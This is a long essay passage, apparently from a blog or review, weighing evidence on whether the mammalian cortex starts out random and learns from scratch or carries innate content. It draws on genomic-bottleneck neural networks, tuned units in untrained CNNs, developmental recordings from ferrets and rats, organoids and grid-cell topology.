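A description of *n* bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ wiring diagrams, so the genome's size limits genes to specifying a tiny fraction of all possible brains. This limit doesn't show whether that fraction includes a cortex that already recognizes faces. It also doesn't show whether the actual cortex starts out random or follows a compact rule, because both can be described briefly.

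### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador uses the arithmetic to argue for innateness. He thinks that the genome encodes most animal behaviour in compressed form, as wiring rules, and that learning builds on the circuits these rules produce.

Part of his case is that animals become competent too quickly to have learned everything. One image-understanding network of the 2010s needed more than 10 million labelled examples. To get that many in a year, a child would have to ask for a label every few seconds, day and night. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. He also cites experiments on deer mice. Different species dig burrows of very different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

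Byrnes's complaint that Zador treats the brain as a single unit seems right about most of these examples. Spiders have no cortex. The mouse's flight from an approaching shadow, another of Zador's cases, runs through the brainstem. The fostering experiments are good evidence that burrowing styles are inherited, but they don't identify the part of the brain responsible. These animals could all behave as they do even if the mammalian cortex did nothing useful at first.

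Two of Zador's examples do concern the cortex in the broad sense. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular spot, and they appear the first time a rat pup explores outside the nest. But which cell represents which spot depends on experience, so Byrnes can attribute the innate part to architecture and learning rules. The other example is the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that people need for recognizing faces. Zador suggests that its circuitry for faces is innate, and that people only have to learn individual faces. Byrnes would be wrong about this area if its circuitry could pick out faces usefully before any learning. Zador's evidence is that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but neither finding shows that the cortex produces this behavior.

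### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, later tested whether a short description can produce a network that works before any training. They used two artificial networks. The large "p-network" (for phenotype) performs a task such as reading digits, and the small "g-network" stands in for the genome.

Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the combination of marker molecules on a real neuron. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair gives the p-network all its weights. The g-network has far fewer adjustable numbers than the p-network has weights, so it has to find regularities in the weights rather than memorize each one.

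The two networks train in alternation:

1. The p-network trains on its task for a short time.
2. The g-network trains to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the neurons' labels.
3. The g-network's output becomes the p-network's new starting weights, and the cycle repeats. (In the harder image task, early rounds blend in the old weights, because an untrained g-network produces hopeless ones.)

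After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues tested p-networks that came straight from the g-network, on images they had not used in training.

| Task | Compression | Random weights | Weights from the g-network, no further training | Ordinary full training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 10% | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 10% | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 10% | 76% | 89% |

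In the first row, fewer than 2,000 numbers generate a network of 636,010 numbers. The method also worked when the p-network learned from reward. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained nearly perfect up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah that learned to run without compression often ended up tumbling on its head or gliding on its back, which earned just as much reward. After only 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran normally from the first trial. The compressed network also adapted faster than an uncompressed one when the researchers increased gravity by half.

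The results for transfer to new tasks were mixed. Starting weights compressed from the photograph task cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying every weight worked equally well but required 92 times as many numbers. Most of the general-purpose content was in the early layers, which process simple visual features, and transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. Starting from weights for digits also slowed learning to recognize clothing, as if the network first had to unlearn the digits.

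This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the size of the genome that the cortex starts out random, but it is much weaker evidence that real brains work this way. The compression ratios are far below 600,000, although Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks might compress much further. Their procedure also feeds learned weights back into the "genome", as if children inherited what their parents had learned. They concede that this is biologically unrealistic but expect natural selection to have a similar effect. Finally, the g-network sets each connection exactly, which in a brain would require wiring machinery that can identify individual cells.

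In one control experiment, they shuffled the weights that the g-network had generated for digits. The shuffled network started at chance but learned much faster than one with ordinary random weights. Its starting state is close to the one Byrnes proposes for the cortex.

Later work has moved towards more brain-like networks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent network, one with internal feedback loops, built from copies of a single module. It had to track whether the last *n* digits in a stream of ones and zeros contained an odd or even number of ones. A small g-network generated the connections between modules. When those connections are trained directly, the number of parameters grows with the number of modules and the square of their size, whereas the g-network hardly needed to grow as the task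 got harder. With small modules, the networks it generated also withstood random damage to their weights better. But the connections that read out the answer still had to be trained in the ordinary way, so this is a model of innate structure that helps learning, not of innate skill.

Work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) bears more directly on the hypothesis. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), they used simulated evolution to adjust only the probability that a cell of one type connects to a nearby cell of another type. The resulting networks could perform some basic computations and control movement innately, although chance still determined which particular cells connected. This presumably worked because the behaviour of a large group of cells can be predictable even when single connections are not. Since wiring can be random from cell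 to cell and still be useful from the start, evidence of local randomness in a real cortex would fit learning from scratch but would not establish it.

### One algorithm, many jobs

Some neuroscientists think that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. This idea, called cortical uniformity, goes back to Vernon Mountcastle. Byrnes is confident that it is mostly right, and uses it to argue that the cortex learns from scratch. In adults, different areas of the cortex handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. Learning easily explains how areas running similar algorithms could do such different things, because the same learning algorithm can develop very different skills from different inputs and training signals. Machine learning has many examples, such as the transformer, a network design that people have trained to produce text, images, music and robot movements.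 Byrnes says he can't see how to make sense of uniformity without learning from scratch.

Nobody seems to believe that the cortex is perfectly uniform. Parts of it have three layers, most of it has six, and the visual cortex of primates has more. The layers vary in thickness and the neurons vary in shape. Byrnes cites Glasser and colleagues (2016), who counted 180 distinguishable areas. Jan, the commenter who questioned what "initialization" means in a brain, added that areas develop differently. Byrnes regards most of these differences as settings of a shared algorithm, like the learning rate or number of layers in an artificial network.

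He supports this by observing that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. An engineer can shrink some components of a neural network until they disappear and have a working learning system at every stage, whereas no series of useful programs leads from a sorting program to one that solves logic puzzles. The gradation is therefore decent evidence that the areas are variants of one design. Zador accepts a similar view, pointing out that visual and auditory cortex have much the same wiring apart from some idiosyncrasies.

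The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared algorithm to uninformative starting weights. A network with random weights and one with weights from a g-network can have the same layers, units and learning rule, but only the second can read digits before training. Two areas of cortex could likewise share an algorithm but start with different useful contents, and their similar layers and cell shapes would not reveal the difference. Byrnes accepts that adult areas have one algorithm and different contents, so the only question is whether genes supply some of those contents in advance.

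Storage space is not an obvious obstacle. The g-network in the first row of the table has 1,973 parameters. At 32 bits each, 180 such networks, one for each cortical area, would take up about 11 million bits, or 0.2% of the genome. This is only an illustration, because real areas are much larger than a digit reader. Development would also have to give each area its own instructions, in a form its cells could carry out.

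Uniformity counts against the older picture of the cortex as a set of separately designed machines. If language depended on a special microcircuit, as Pinker has suggested, one might expect language areas to look more unusual than they do. The concentration of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem, described earlier, is also evidence against that picture, since one way to build specialized circuits is to use a variety of specialized cells. So uniformity makes extensive innate content in the cortex less likely, but it doesn't rule out modest amounts.

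### Why would selection leave the starting weights random?

Zador imagines two species that are equally capable as adults. One performs at 98% of its adult level from birth, and the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn. All else being equal, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and it breeds sooner. Jan raised a similar point with Byrnes, asking why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start on detecting edges, which have been part of the visual world for as long as there have been eyes.

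Shuvaev and colleagues express the advantage with a simple model:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − α(1 − *c*(*t*))]

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that an animal is still alive at time *t*, *c*(*t*) is the share of its responses that are correct, and α determines how much mistakes reduce survival. If α is 0.1 and the animals learn nothing for ten time steps, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving, while one that is right 10% of the time has a 39% chance. In their simulation, animals with high innate performance replaced the others within several dozen generations.

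Byrnes replied with the example of convolutional networks, whose built-in biases are in the architecture and not in the starting weights. Jan answered that this example cuts the other way, since people invented convolutional networks because fully connected networks with random weights were poor at classifying images. Byrnes pointed out that replacing one with the other just means switching to a better learning-from-scratch algorithm. He is right about this, and the exchange shows that selection could improve the cortex a great deal without touching its initial weights. (He also argues that evolution couldn't preset the weights if the cortex randomly mixes its inputs, an argument that depends more on the cerebellum.)

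But the reply addresses only half of Zador's point. An architectural bias speeds up learning but doesn't improve an animal's performance before it has learned. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, compressed weights gave the network a better start on the original task, after which it learned at the same rate as any other. They note that an animal would benefit from both a better start and faster learning. To explain why selection hasn't provided both, Byrnes must also claim that a newborn loses little by having a useless cortex.

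For mammals this is plausible. If the brainstem can already run breathing and suckling, and a mother does most of the rest, a few correct outputs from the cortex may hardly affect survival. The survival model doesn't account for this, because it makes all of an animal's performance depend on one network. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why young mammals are helpless for so long. The model also leaves out the harm done by innate content that turns out to be wrong. The house-number and clothing experiments suggest that such harm does occur, depending on the content. General visual features helped with a new task, while specialized late-stage weights hindered it. On that basis, selection would be most likely to preset the early stages of sensory processing, where the same features are useful to every generation. Edge detection is the obvious candidate, and young animals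 have neurons tuned to the orientation of edges before they have seen anything.

### Tuned units in random networks

Several simulations suggest that neurons tuned to number or faces can appear by accident. Researchers who find such neurons in a young animal often infer instead that the tuning is innate in the strong sense that genes specified it.

The best-known studies of untrained networks were by a group at the Korean university KAIST. Convolutional networks are a standard model of the part of the visual system that recognizes objects, and Kim and colleagues (2021) showed pictures of dots to one with random weights. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021) reports that some units responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. Their tuning resembled that of neurons in animals, and their activity was enough to judge which of two pictures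 had more dots, even when the size or total area of the dots was misleading. This happens because some units in earlier layers respond more as the number of dots rises, while others respond less. A later unit that happens to receive a suitable mixture of the two will respond most to a number in between.

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), from the same group, did the same for faces in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They tested 100 randomly weighted networks. In the last convolutional layer, which has 43,264 units, they found on average 250 that responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. At the significance level they used, chance alone would produce about 40 at most. The units also preferred faces in new sets of pictures, and were about as selective as face neurons in monkeys. Of 1,000 other object categories, 39 also had units tuned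 to them, including a flower called the gazania. Objects with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have the most such units.

Researchers dispute how much of this is real, at least for number. An earlier study had found that 9.6% of the units in a network trained to recognize objects were number-selective. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same test to an untrained network and got 12.8%, which they took as a sign that the test was faulty. Shortly afterward, Kim and colleagues presented number tuning in untrained networks as a discovery. The earlier study had used only 336 images, seven for each combination of number and picture style. When Zhang and Wu used 20 per combination, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero, while the share in the untrained network also fell sharply.

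Zhang and Wu conclude that the number units were a product of small samples, but the definition of a number-selective unit could also explain their result. To qualify, a unit had to respond to number and show no detectable response to the style of the picture. With more images, even a slight response to style becomes detectable and disqualifies the unit. If the responses were pure noise, about 1% of units would pass the test for number, so chance doesn't easily account for 12.8%. Many of the units probably carry information about number, mixed with information about other things.

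Work on whole groups of units supports this reading. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested trained networks on 16,000 pictures of everyday objects and found that at most 0.39% of units were number-selective. The networks they had trained explicitly on number still judged it fairly well, so the information was probably spread over many units. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, compared untrained networks with ones trained to recognize objects. Given two pictures, a simple classifier using the untrained network's activity picked the one with more dots 84.5% of the time, against 85.4% for the trained network. When the task was to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white dots, and the other picture had more white dots in total, the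 untrained network scored 49.9%, which is chance, and the trained one 60.6%. Training had made the network represent number and proportion more separately. Young children also do poorly on conflicts like this and improve with age.

Face tuning has similar limits. *Challenging the Classical View* (2023) tested whether an untrained network could recognize people and their expressions from a new angle, and reports accuracies of 6–14% for identity and about 16% for expression, which was close to chance. In Baek and colleagues' networks, training on pictures that included labelled faces sharpened face tuning, while training on pictures with almost no faces weakened it.

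Random connections in a layered network may be enough to produce neurons tuned to faces or number, so finding such neurons in an inexperienced animal is poor evidence either that genes specified the tuning or that the animal learned it. This may not apply to real brains, because convolutional networks use the same filter at every position in the picture, and Baek and colleagues admit that brains don't.

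Accidental tuning also does not make a cortex useful. In all these studies, a classifier had to learn from examples which units to rely on. The face units of a random network are in different places each time, so genes could not connect them in advance to a circuit that makes a baby look at faces. This is Turner's inaccessibility problem on a small scale. By Byrnes's definition, such a network still has to learn from scratch, although it starts with some usefully tuned units. Neurons with the same tuning in the same place in every newborn would be much harder to explain with random weights, especially if those neurons already influenced the animal's behavior.

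## Measurements of wiring and activity in the developing cortex

Some neurons in the visual cortex prefer edges at a particular angle before the animal has seen any edges. One might fire strongly for a vertical bar, weakly for a tilted bar and hardly at all for a horizontal one. This orientation tuning is the best-studied candidate for an innate function of the cortex. The thalamic neurons that pass on signals from the eye have almost no orientation tuning, according to *Statistics and geometry of orientation selectivity in primary visual cortex*, so most of the tuning must come from the connections within the cortex or leading into it.

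The classic explanation, by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, requires orderly connections. Some thalamic cells respond to a spot of light and others to a dark spot. A cortical neuron with inputs from a row of light-spot cells and a parallel row of dark-spot cells will respond most to an edge aligned with the rows. Genes could guide each neuron to suitable inputs, or activity could organize those inputs. A random assortment might also be good enough.

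### Orientation tuning before vision

Kittens open their eyes about a week after birth and ferrets after about a month, and both already have tuned neurons by then. This alone doesn't show that tuning develops without visual experience, because dim, blurry light gets through closed eyelids and can activate the visual cortex. But *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development* reports that ferrets still developed orientation tuning when kept in the dark from before the age at which light through their eyelids could activate the cortex. Mice also have tuned neurons at eye opening. *Rapid development of motion-streak coding in the mouse visual cortex* reports them even in the higher visual areas, though the pups may have briefly seen their cage before the recordings.

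In cats and ferrets, neurons that respond best to edges at similar angles sit close together, and the preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface of the cortex. Kittens deprived of vision in both eyes for their first three weeks still develop a normal map of these angles, according to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*. With longer deprivation, the map deteriorates. The same review reports that the cortex devotes more space to horizontal and vertical edges than to oblique ones. Studies of monkeys and ferrets indicate that animals can develop this bias without seeing a world full of horizontals and verticals. The cortex therefore seems to be prepared for a specific feature of its surroundings before experiencing it.

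Other properties depend more on vision. In adult cats and ferrets, most neurons in the visual cortex respond more when a bar moves one way than the other, but this preference is missing when the eyes first open. *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons* reports that in ferrets, the inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells, become tuned to orientation only after the eyes open. The role of vision also differs between species. *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* points out that tuning in mice continues to mature in complete darkness. Ferrets need vision for normal development in the upper layers of the cortex, but not in layer 4, where most signals from the thalamus arrive.

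### Strong responses that differ every time

Researchers usually measure a neuron's tuning by showing an animal the same pattern many times and averaging the responses. But the animal may have to act after a single look, so a neuron can be tuned on average without being much use to it.

Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues (2022), in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, examined responses on individual trials. They opened ferrets' eyes a few days early, showed the animals moving stripes and filmed the visual cortex using a sensor that glows when neurons are active. The responses were about as strong as those of ferrets with visual experience and formed similar patches of activity. But the same stripes produced a very different arrangement of patches each time, and the arrangement drifted during the few seconds the stripes were on screen.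 Averaging over many trials revealed a weak orientation map, like those found in earlier studies.

Within four days of normal eye opening, the responses became much more repeatable, and it became much easier to tell from the activity which way the stripes ran. To check whether age alone explained this, Trägenap and colleagues stitched the eyelids of three ferrets shut for a week, starting at the normal age of eye opening. These ferrets' responses remained unreliable. The group was small, and blurry light through closed lids can itself degrade tuning, so the stitching may have done some damage as well as withholding experience. Still, it is hard to explain the result if the cortex was following a fixed timetable that didn't need vision.

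The proposed explanation involves two sets of connections. Feedforward connections carry signals in from the eye, while recurrent connections link cortical neurons with each other. The recurrent connections amplify certain patterns of activity, and these patterns also tend to appear spontaneously, when there is nothing to see. In a simple linear model, a pattern that feeds back on itself with strength λ settles at

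response = input / (1 − λ)

The network amplifies the pattern tenfold if λ is 0.9, but not at all if λ is 0, in which case random noise can easily swamp the signal. At eye opening, visual input mostly doesn't match the patterns that the network amplifies. Experience then aligns the two by changing the feedforward connections, the recurrent ones or both.

Under this model, responses in ferrets that could already see should have been more stable when they more closely resembled the spontaneous patterns, and the recordings confirmed this. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns to See* describes later evidence of poor alignment between layers. In animals without visual experience, the joint activity of layer 4 and the layers above it was not specific to orientation.

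These experiments come close to measuring what the learning-from-scratch hypothesis is about. The cortex's first responses to the same stripes were slightly more alike than random patterns would be, so they carried some information about orientation, though nobody has shown that a ferret could use it. On a strict reading of Byrnes's definition, even a faint signal could count against the hypothesis if it helped the animal. But an innate edge detector should respond in roughly the same way each time the same edge appears, and the cortex's first responses were mostly inconsistent.

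Experience can also change which angles the cortex represents. In *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice*, Yoshida, Ozawa and Tanaka (2012) fitted mice with goggles that let them see only vertical edges. After a week, more neurons preferred vertical and fewer preferred the other angles.

### Tuning from random connections

The weak early tuning might not need any special wiring. In *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018) simulated a visual cortex in which every neuron receives input from randomly chosen thalamic cells that respond to nearby spots in the visual field. The thalamic cells have no orientation tuning.

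If a neuron's light-spot inputs happen to lie slightly to the left of its dark-spot inputs, it will respond a little more to vertical edges than to horizontal ones. This preference is small compared with the neuron's total input, most of which is the same whatever the angle. But the simulated network has strong inhibition, which cancels most of this shared input and leaves the part that depends on angle. In earlier models, the tuning faded as each neuron received more inputs, because the chance differences in their positions averaged out. With strong inhibition, the tuning remained when the number of inputs per neuron rose from 25 to 100.

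If tuning arises by accident in this way, a neuron's preferred angle should depend on the width of the stripes. A neuron that prefers vertical for narrow stripes might prefer a tilted angle for wide ones. A neuron wired as Hubel and Wiesel proposed would keep its preference. Pattadkal and colleagues tested this in mice, recording from 38 neurons with electrodes and 606 by imaging. Doubling the width of the stripes shifted the preferred angle by an average of 30° in the model, 30° in the electrode recordings and 22° in the imaging. (If the two preferences were completely unrelated, the average difference would be 45°.) Some mouse neurons kept their preference and others changed it a lot, much as in the model.

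So random wiring may explain much of the orientation tuning in mice, as it explains tuned units in untrained artificial networks. The model closely resembles local random initialization, because chemical gradients determine roughly which part of the visual field a neuron receives signals from, and chance determines the rest of its wiring. The model fits cats, ferrets and monkeys less well, because their neurons usually keep the same preferred angle at different stripe widths, and neighbouring neurons share preferences. Some rule must produce this order, but it could be fairly simple, such as neurons exciting their near neighbours and inhibiting those slightly farther away.

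Orientation maps are laid out differently in different ferrets, which matters for the inaccessibility argument. Genes may guarantee that some neurons will respond to vertical edges, but a genetically specified mechanism can't depend on those neurons being at a particular spot.

### Rules about which cells connect

Other evidence contradicts the idea that wiring within a small patch of cortex is completely random. In 2009 Yu and colleagues reported that excitatory neurons in the mouse cortex that descend from the same parent cell are more likely to connect with each other than with unrelated neurons at the same distance. In 2012 they linked this preference to electrical junctions that sister cells form early in development.

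This rule is an exception to the simplest form of local randomness. It favours connections between sister cells, but it doesn't specify that one family should respond to faces and another to vertical edges. What a family comes to represent could still depend on chance and on the signals it receives. In the scheme of Elman and colleagues, such a rule counts as local architecture unless someone finds that particular families of cells have particular jobs from the start.

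The same goes for layers. Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, end in particular layers of the cortex. Those from the visual thalamus, for instance, go mainly to layer 4, and in rodents they start to do so around birth, well before the eyes open. Genes evidently specify much about which types of cell connect, which is again a matter of architecture.

In 2025, the MICrONS project published a series of papers describing a much more detailed wiring diagram of about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from an adult mouse. The researchers recorded the activity of many of its neurons and then traced their connections with electron microscopes. They found that neurons with similar responses connect more often than the closeness of their fibres would predict. This holds within and between layers, and also between visual areas. Different types of inhibitory neurons also connect to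 different targets.

This mouse had been able to see for most of its life, so its wiring diagram can't show whether growth or learning connected neurons with similar responses. Genes or common ancestry might have brought the neurons together, and their connections then gave them similar responses. Or the neurons might have started with similar responses by chance, fired together often, and strengthened their connections as a result. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* notes that visual experience increases connections between cortical neurons with similar preferences. To separate growth from learning, researchers would need comparable diagrams of younger animals, including some that had grown up without visual input or with their neural activity blocked. They would also need diagrams of more than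 one brain to tell which connections recur across animals.

### Brains that assemble without signals

Blocking all communication between neurons has little effect on the brain's basic construction. In 2000, Verhage and colleagues reported that mice unable to release neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across most synapses, still assembled their brains. In *Activity-independent neuronal network formation in the brain* (2017), Brose, Sigler and colleagues found that neurons in a brain region important for learning and memory could form structurally normal networks without synaptic transmission. A team led by Anton Maximov at the Scripps Research Institute got similar results the same year. Maximov concluded that the assembly of circuits needed for cognition is "largely controlled by intrinsic genetic programs" (Neuroscience News, *Closer Look at Brain Circuits Reveals Important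 Role of Genetics*).

These findings are evidence against the idea that neurons need to exchange signals to form synapses at all. They aren't evidence against Byrnes's view, because an untrained artificial network also has all its connections. "Structurally normal" means that a network has roughly the right number and kind of synapses in roughly the right places, not necessarily that each cell has found the partners it would have in a working brain.

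It is also hard to test what the silent circuits could do, because a mouse that can't release neurotransmitters can't breathe or respond to a visual edge.

### Practice data from the retina

In a normal animal, the visual system is active long before the animal can see. *Cross-Talk of Low-Level Sensory and High-Level Cognitive Processing* explains that the retinal waves mentioned earlier spread across a young rodent's retina before it responds to light, then travel through the thalamus to the visual cortex. The cortex also generates some spontaneous activity itself. Trägenap and colleagues note that the ferret cortex produces patchy patterns of activity at least ten days before eye opening, even when experimenters silence its input from the thalamus. These patterns partly predict the later orientation map.

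A retinal wave resembles a very crude moving image, with an edge but no objects such as faces or trees. It makes neighbouring cells in the retina fire at nearly the same time. The cortex could use this to learn which of its inputs come from neighbouring points, with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides are active together. Inputs from distant parts of the retina rarely fire together, so their synapses would be strengthened less. Connolly reports in *Neurons Wire Together in Early Brain Development Through Spontaneous Activity* that Michael Crair and colleagues concluded that spontaneous activity instructs growing axons in a Hebbian way. According to *Developmental stage-specific spontaneous activity contributes to callosal axon projections*, such activity also contributes to the connections between the two halves of the cortex.

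Much of the evidence comes from mice that lack the beta-2 subunit, which is part of some receptors for acetylcholine. Acetylcholine drives the early waves, so the waves in these mice are abnormal. Fibres from the two eyes normally separate into distinct territories in the brain, but in these mice they stay mixed. The brain's map of the visual field is also blurred, although its overall layout still forms. This roughly fits the idea that chemical gradients set up a coarse map and activity refines it. But the mutation affects receptors all over the body, so some of the damage could have causes other than the abnormal waves.

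Orientation tuning has a more complicated relationship with the waves. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* finds that some cells in the mouse retina are tuned to orientation, and that this tuning develops largely without waves or vision. The cortex may therefore inherit a little of its tuning from the eye. But the adult map in the cortex doesn't develop normally if experimenters abolish both spontaneous and visually driven activity, whereas it does if they abolish vision alone. Spontaneous activity thus appears to help form a map that people might otherwise attribute to genes because it develops even in animals raised in the dark.

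Experiments with ferrets suggest that the content of early activity matters, not just its presence. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset* describes animals whose eyes the researchers opened before the normal time. All four became more selective for an artificial, scrambled pattern used in training. Around the normal time of eye opening, the influence of experience changed from instructive to permissive, meaning the cortex began to need experience to mature but no longer copied what it was shown. Although the sample is small, the result supports the idea that before eye opening the cortex adapts to whatever activity it gets, which would normally be the waves.

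Real images at this age can even be harmful. Another group opened ferrets' eyes 25 days after birth, while the waves were still occurring, and gave the animals eight hours of visual experience over four days. *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex* reports abnormal responses in the cortex afterwards. Genes may control what the cortex learns from partly by setting when the eyes open.

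Byrnes counts the waves as training data. A nativist, who thinks much of the mind is innate, could describe the same process as a genetic instruction delivered indirectly. Genes build the cells that make the waves, so nearly every member of the species gets the same training, and the outcome is about as predictable as if genes had set the synapses directly. Similarly, a programmer might write a short program to generate practice images for an untrained network. The network would learn everything from the images, but all the information in them would come from the programmer.

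I don't think anything observable divides these two descriptions, as long as both sides agree on what the waves do.

The waves' relevance to human values depends on how much the cortex can learn from them. They can give it a sharper map of the visual field and perhaps some tuning to edges, and they can put that map in a predictable place, where genes could use it. But the waves contain no information about friendship or death, so they can't help genes target the neurons that will later encode those concepts.

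### Sequences in the young hippocampus

The hippocampus also produces organized activity early in life. When a rat rests after running along a track, its place cells often fire in the same order as they did during the run, but much faster. This is called replay, and it probably helps the rat remember. Some researchers have also found sequences during sleep that match a track the rat has not visited yet, which they call preplay.

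Farooq and Dragoi (2019) recorded from rat pups to find out when such sequences begin. By the third week after birth, the hippocampus was producing sequences that resembled those it would later use on a straight track, and more experience during that week did not improve them. Neuroscience News' *Tracking the Birth of Memories* (2019) reports that experiences at this stage left no lasting changes in the patterns. Signs of activity that could store a particular experience long term first appeared early in the fourth week. *Experience of Euclidean geometry sculpts the development and dynamics* later reported that rats raised inside spheres, with no straight paths to walk along, still had preplay of a straight track at 24 days old.

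Silva and colleagues have challenged preplay, as *Linking temporal coordination of hippocampal activity to memory function* mentions. *Coordinated Emergence of Hippocampal Replay and Theta Sequences during Post-natal Development* also describes more limited abilities in the early weeks. At 17 days, the resting hippocampus could reactivate single locations a pup had just visited, but ordered sequences describing longer paths emerged only gradually.

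Even if preplay is real, the hippocampus need not contain a map of places the animal has never been. Breffle, Germaine and colleagues simulated a network whose neurons belong to randomly chosen, overlapping clusters. Cells connect only within clusters, and about 8% of all possible connections exist. The main version has 15 clusters, and the average cell belongs to 1.25 of them. The network receives simple signals that grow or fade along a track, with random strengths that depend on the cluster. It has no stored map and doesn't learn, but its cells still have place fields, locations where they fire most. During simulated sleep, the network also produces sequences that match the order of those fields, because the same clusters shape both the fields and the sequences.

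Breffle and colleagues compared the model with recordings from rats. For both, they measured how closely the sleep sequences followed a path along the track, before and after shuffling the sequences in time. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions for real and shuffled sequences was 0.29 in the model and 0.078 in the rats. Preplay in the rats was statistically clear but weak, and random clusters were more than enough to produce it.

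Ready-made sequences could still be useful, because a rat may learn a new route faster by attaching it to an existing sequence than by building one from nothing. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* reports that rats on an unfamiliar detour quickly used sequences that had already appeared during their previous sleep. But a rat can't use a sequence to decide where to go until it has attached something to that sequence. This is close to Byrnes's picture of the hippocampus as an empty memory, except that the memory has an innate way of organizing what it stores.

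### Sequences in brain organoids

Brain organoids are small lumps of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, and they develop some of the structure of a brain. They have no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed human organoids on chips with 26,400 recording sites, up to 1,024 of which could record at once. Every few seconds, many neurons fired together in a burst that lasted several hundred milliseconds. On average, 28% of the neurons took part in every burst, and these neurons tended to peak in the same order each time. Mouse organoids and slices of newborn mouse cortex had similar sequences, though those in the slices were less regular.

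The researchers also separated neurons from mouse cortex and let them reconnect in a flat dish. These cultures produced bursts but no lasting sequences. They were also spontaneously active, so activity alone can't explain the difference. Something about growing in three dimensions, with a mixture of cell types in a tissue-like arrangement, seems to be necessary.

UC Santa Cruz, where several of the researchers work, announced the results under the headline *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025). The experiments provide no reason to believe that the instructions are "for understanding the world". A repeating sequence need not be about anything, and an organoid has no behaviour that the sequence could improve. The preprint attributed the sequences to an "innate preconfigured architecture". The published abstract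 by van der Molen and colleagues drops the word "innate", which seems wise because some of the organoids were months old, and their synapses had plenty of time to change in response to their own activity.

### A map before the first steps

Grid cells are a harder case for the hypothesis. They are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and each fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. As a rat walks in a straight line, the activity of a group of grid cells goes through a cycle and returns to where it started. Walking in another direction takes the group through a second cycle. Two angles, one for each cycle, are therefore enough to describe the state of the whole group. The possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. One angle is enough for head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a certain way, so their states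 form a ring.

Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026), in *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, recorded from large groups of neurons in rat pups. The neurons' activity formed rings by the ninth day after birth and tori by the tenth, when the pups' eyes and ears were still closed and they couldn't yet walk on all fours. The pups began to explore at around 15 or 16 days. Their internal maps then gradually lined up with landmarks, and the cells had stable, regular firing fields by three weeks.

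This is much more specific than a repeating burst. A torus is the right shape for keeping track of position on a flat surface, and the cortex has it before the pup starts to explore. Guardamagna and colleagues call the rings and tori "instinctive computational motifs". If they are right, genes supply more than a general-purpose learner in this part of the cortex.

The torus is still compatible with Byrnes's definition, because he allows any amount of innate architecture. Coordinates are useful only once they correspond to something, and their correspondence with landmarks took days of exploration to develop. How the torus becomes linked to the pup's own movements is less clear. If the activity moved around the torus correctly on the pup's first walk, the cortex might be able to keep track of the way back to the nest without any practice at walking. Byrnes would then have to argue that the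 pup had learned the link from earlier movements in the nest, or that structures outside the cortex had supplied it. An experiment that silenced the entorhinal cortex until just before the first walk could help show whether the link is innate or learned.

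## Experiments and injuries that change what the cortex receives

If an area of cortex learns its function, giving it different input should give it a different function. If its function is built in, it should carry on as before or stop working. Experimenters have tested this by rerouting nerve fibres in newborn ferrets, and blindness, deafness and strokes also change the cortex's input in people. The test is imperfect because a built-in circuit that did something very general, such as picking out contrasts between neighbouring inputs, would also seem to take on a new function when its input changed.

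### How the cortex gets its areas

Vision, touch and hearing occupy much the same places in every healthy human brain, and genes begin to lay out these areas before the senses send any signals. In the embryonic mouse, the genes Emx2 and Pax6 are most active in different parts of the cortex, Emx2 towards the back and Pax6 towards the front and side. Cells at the front edge release a protein, Fgf8, which gets scarcer with distance. The local levels of all three mark each cell's approximate position. Mice without working Emx2 develop smaller visual areas than normal and larger frontal ones.

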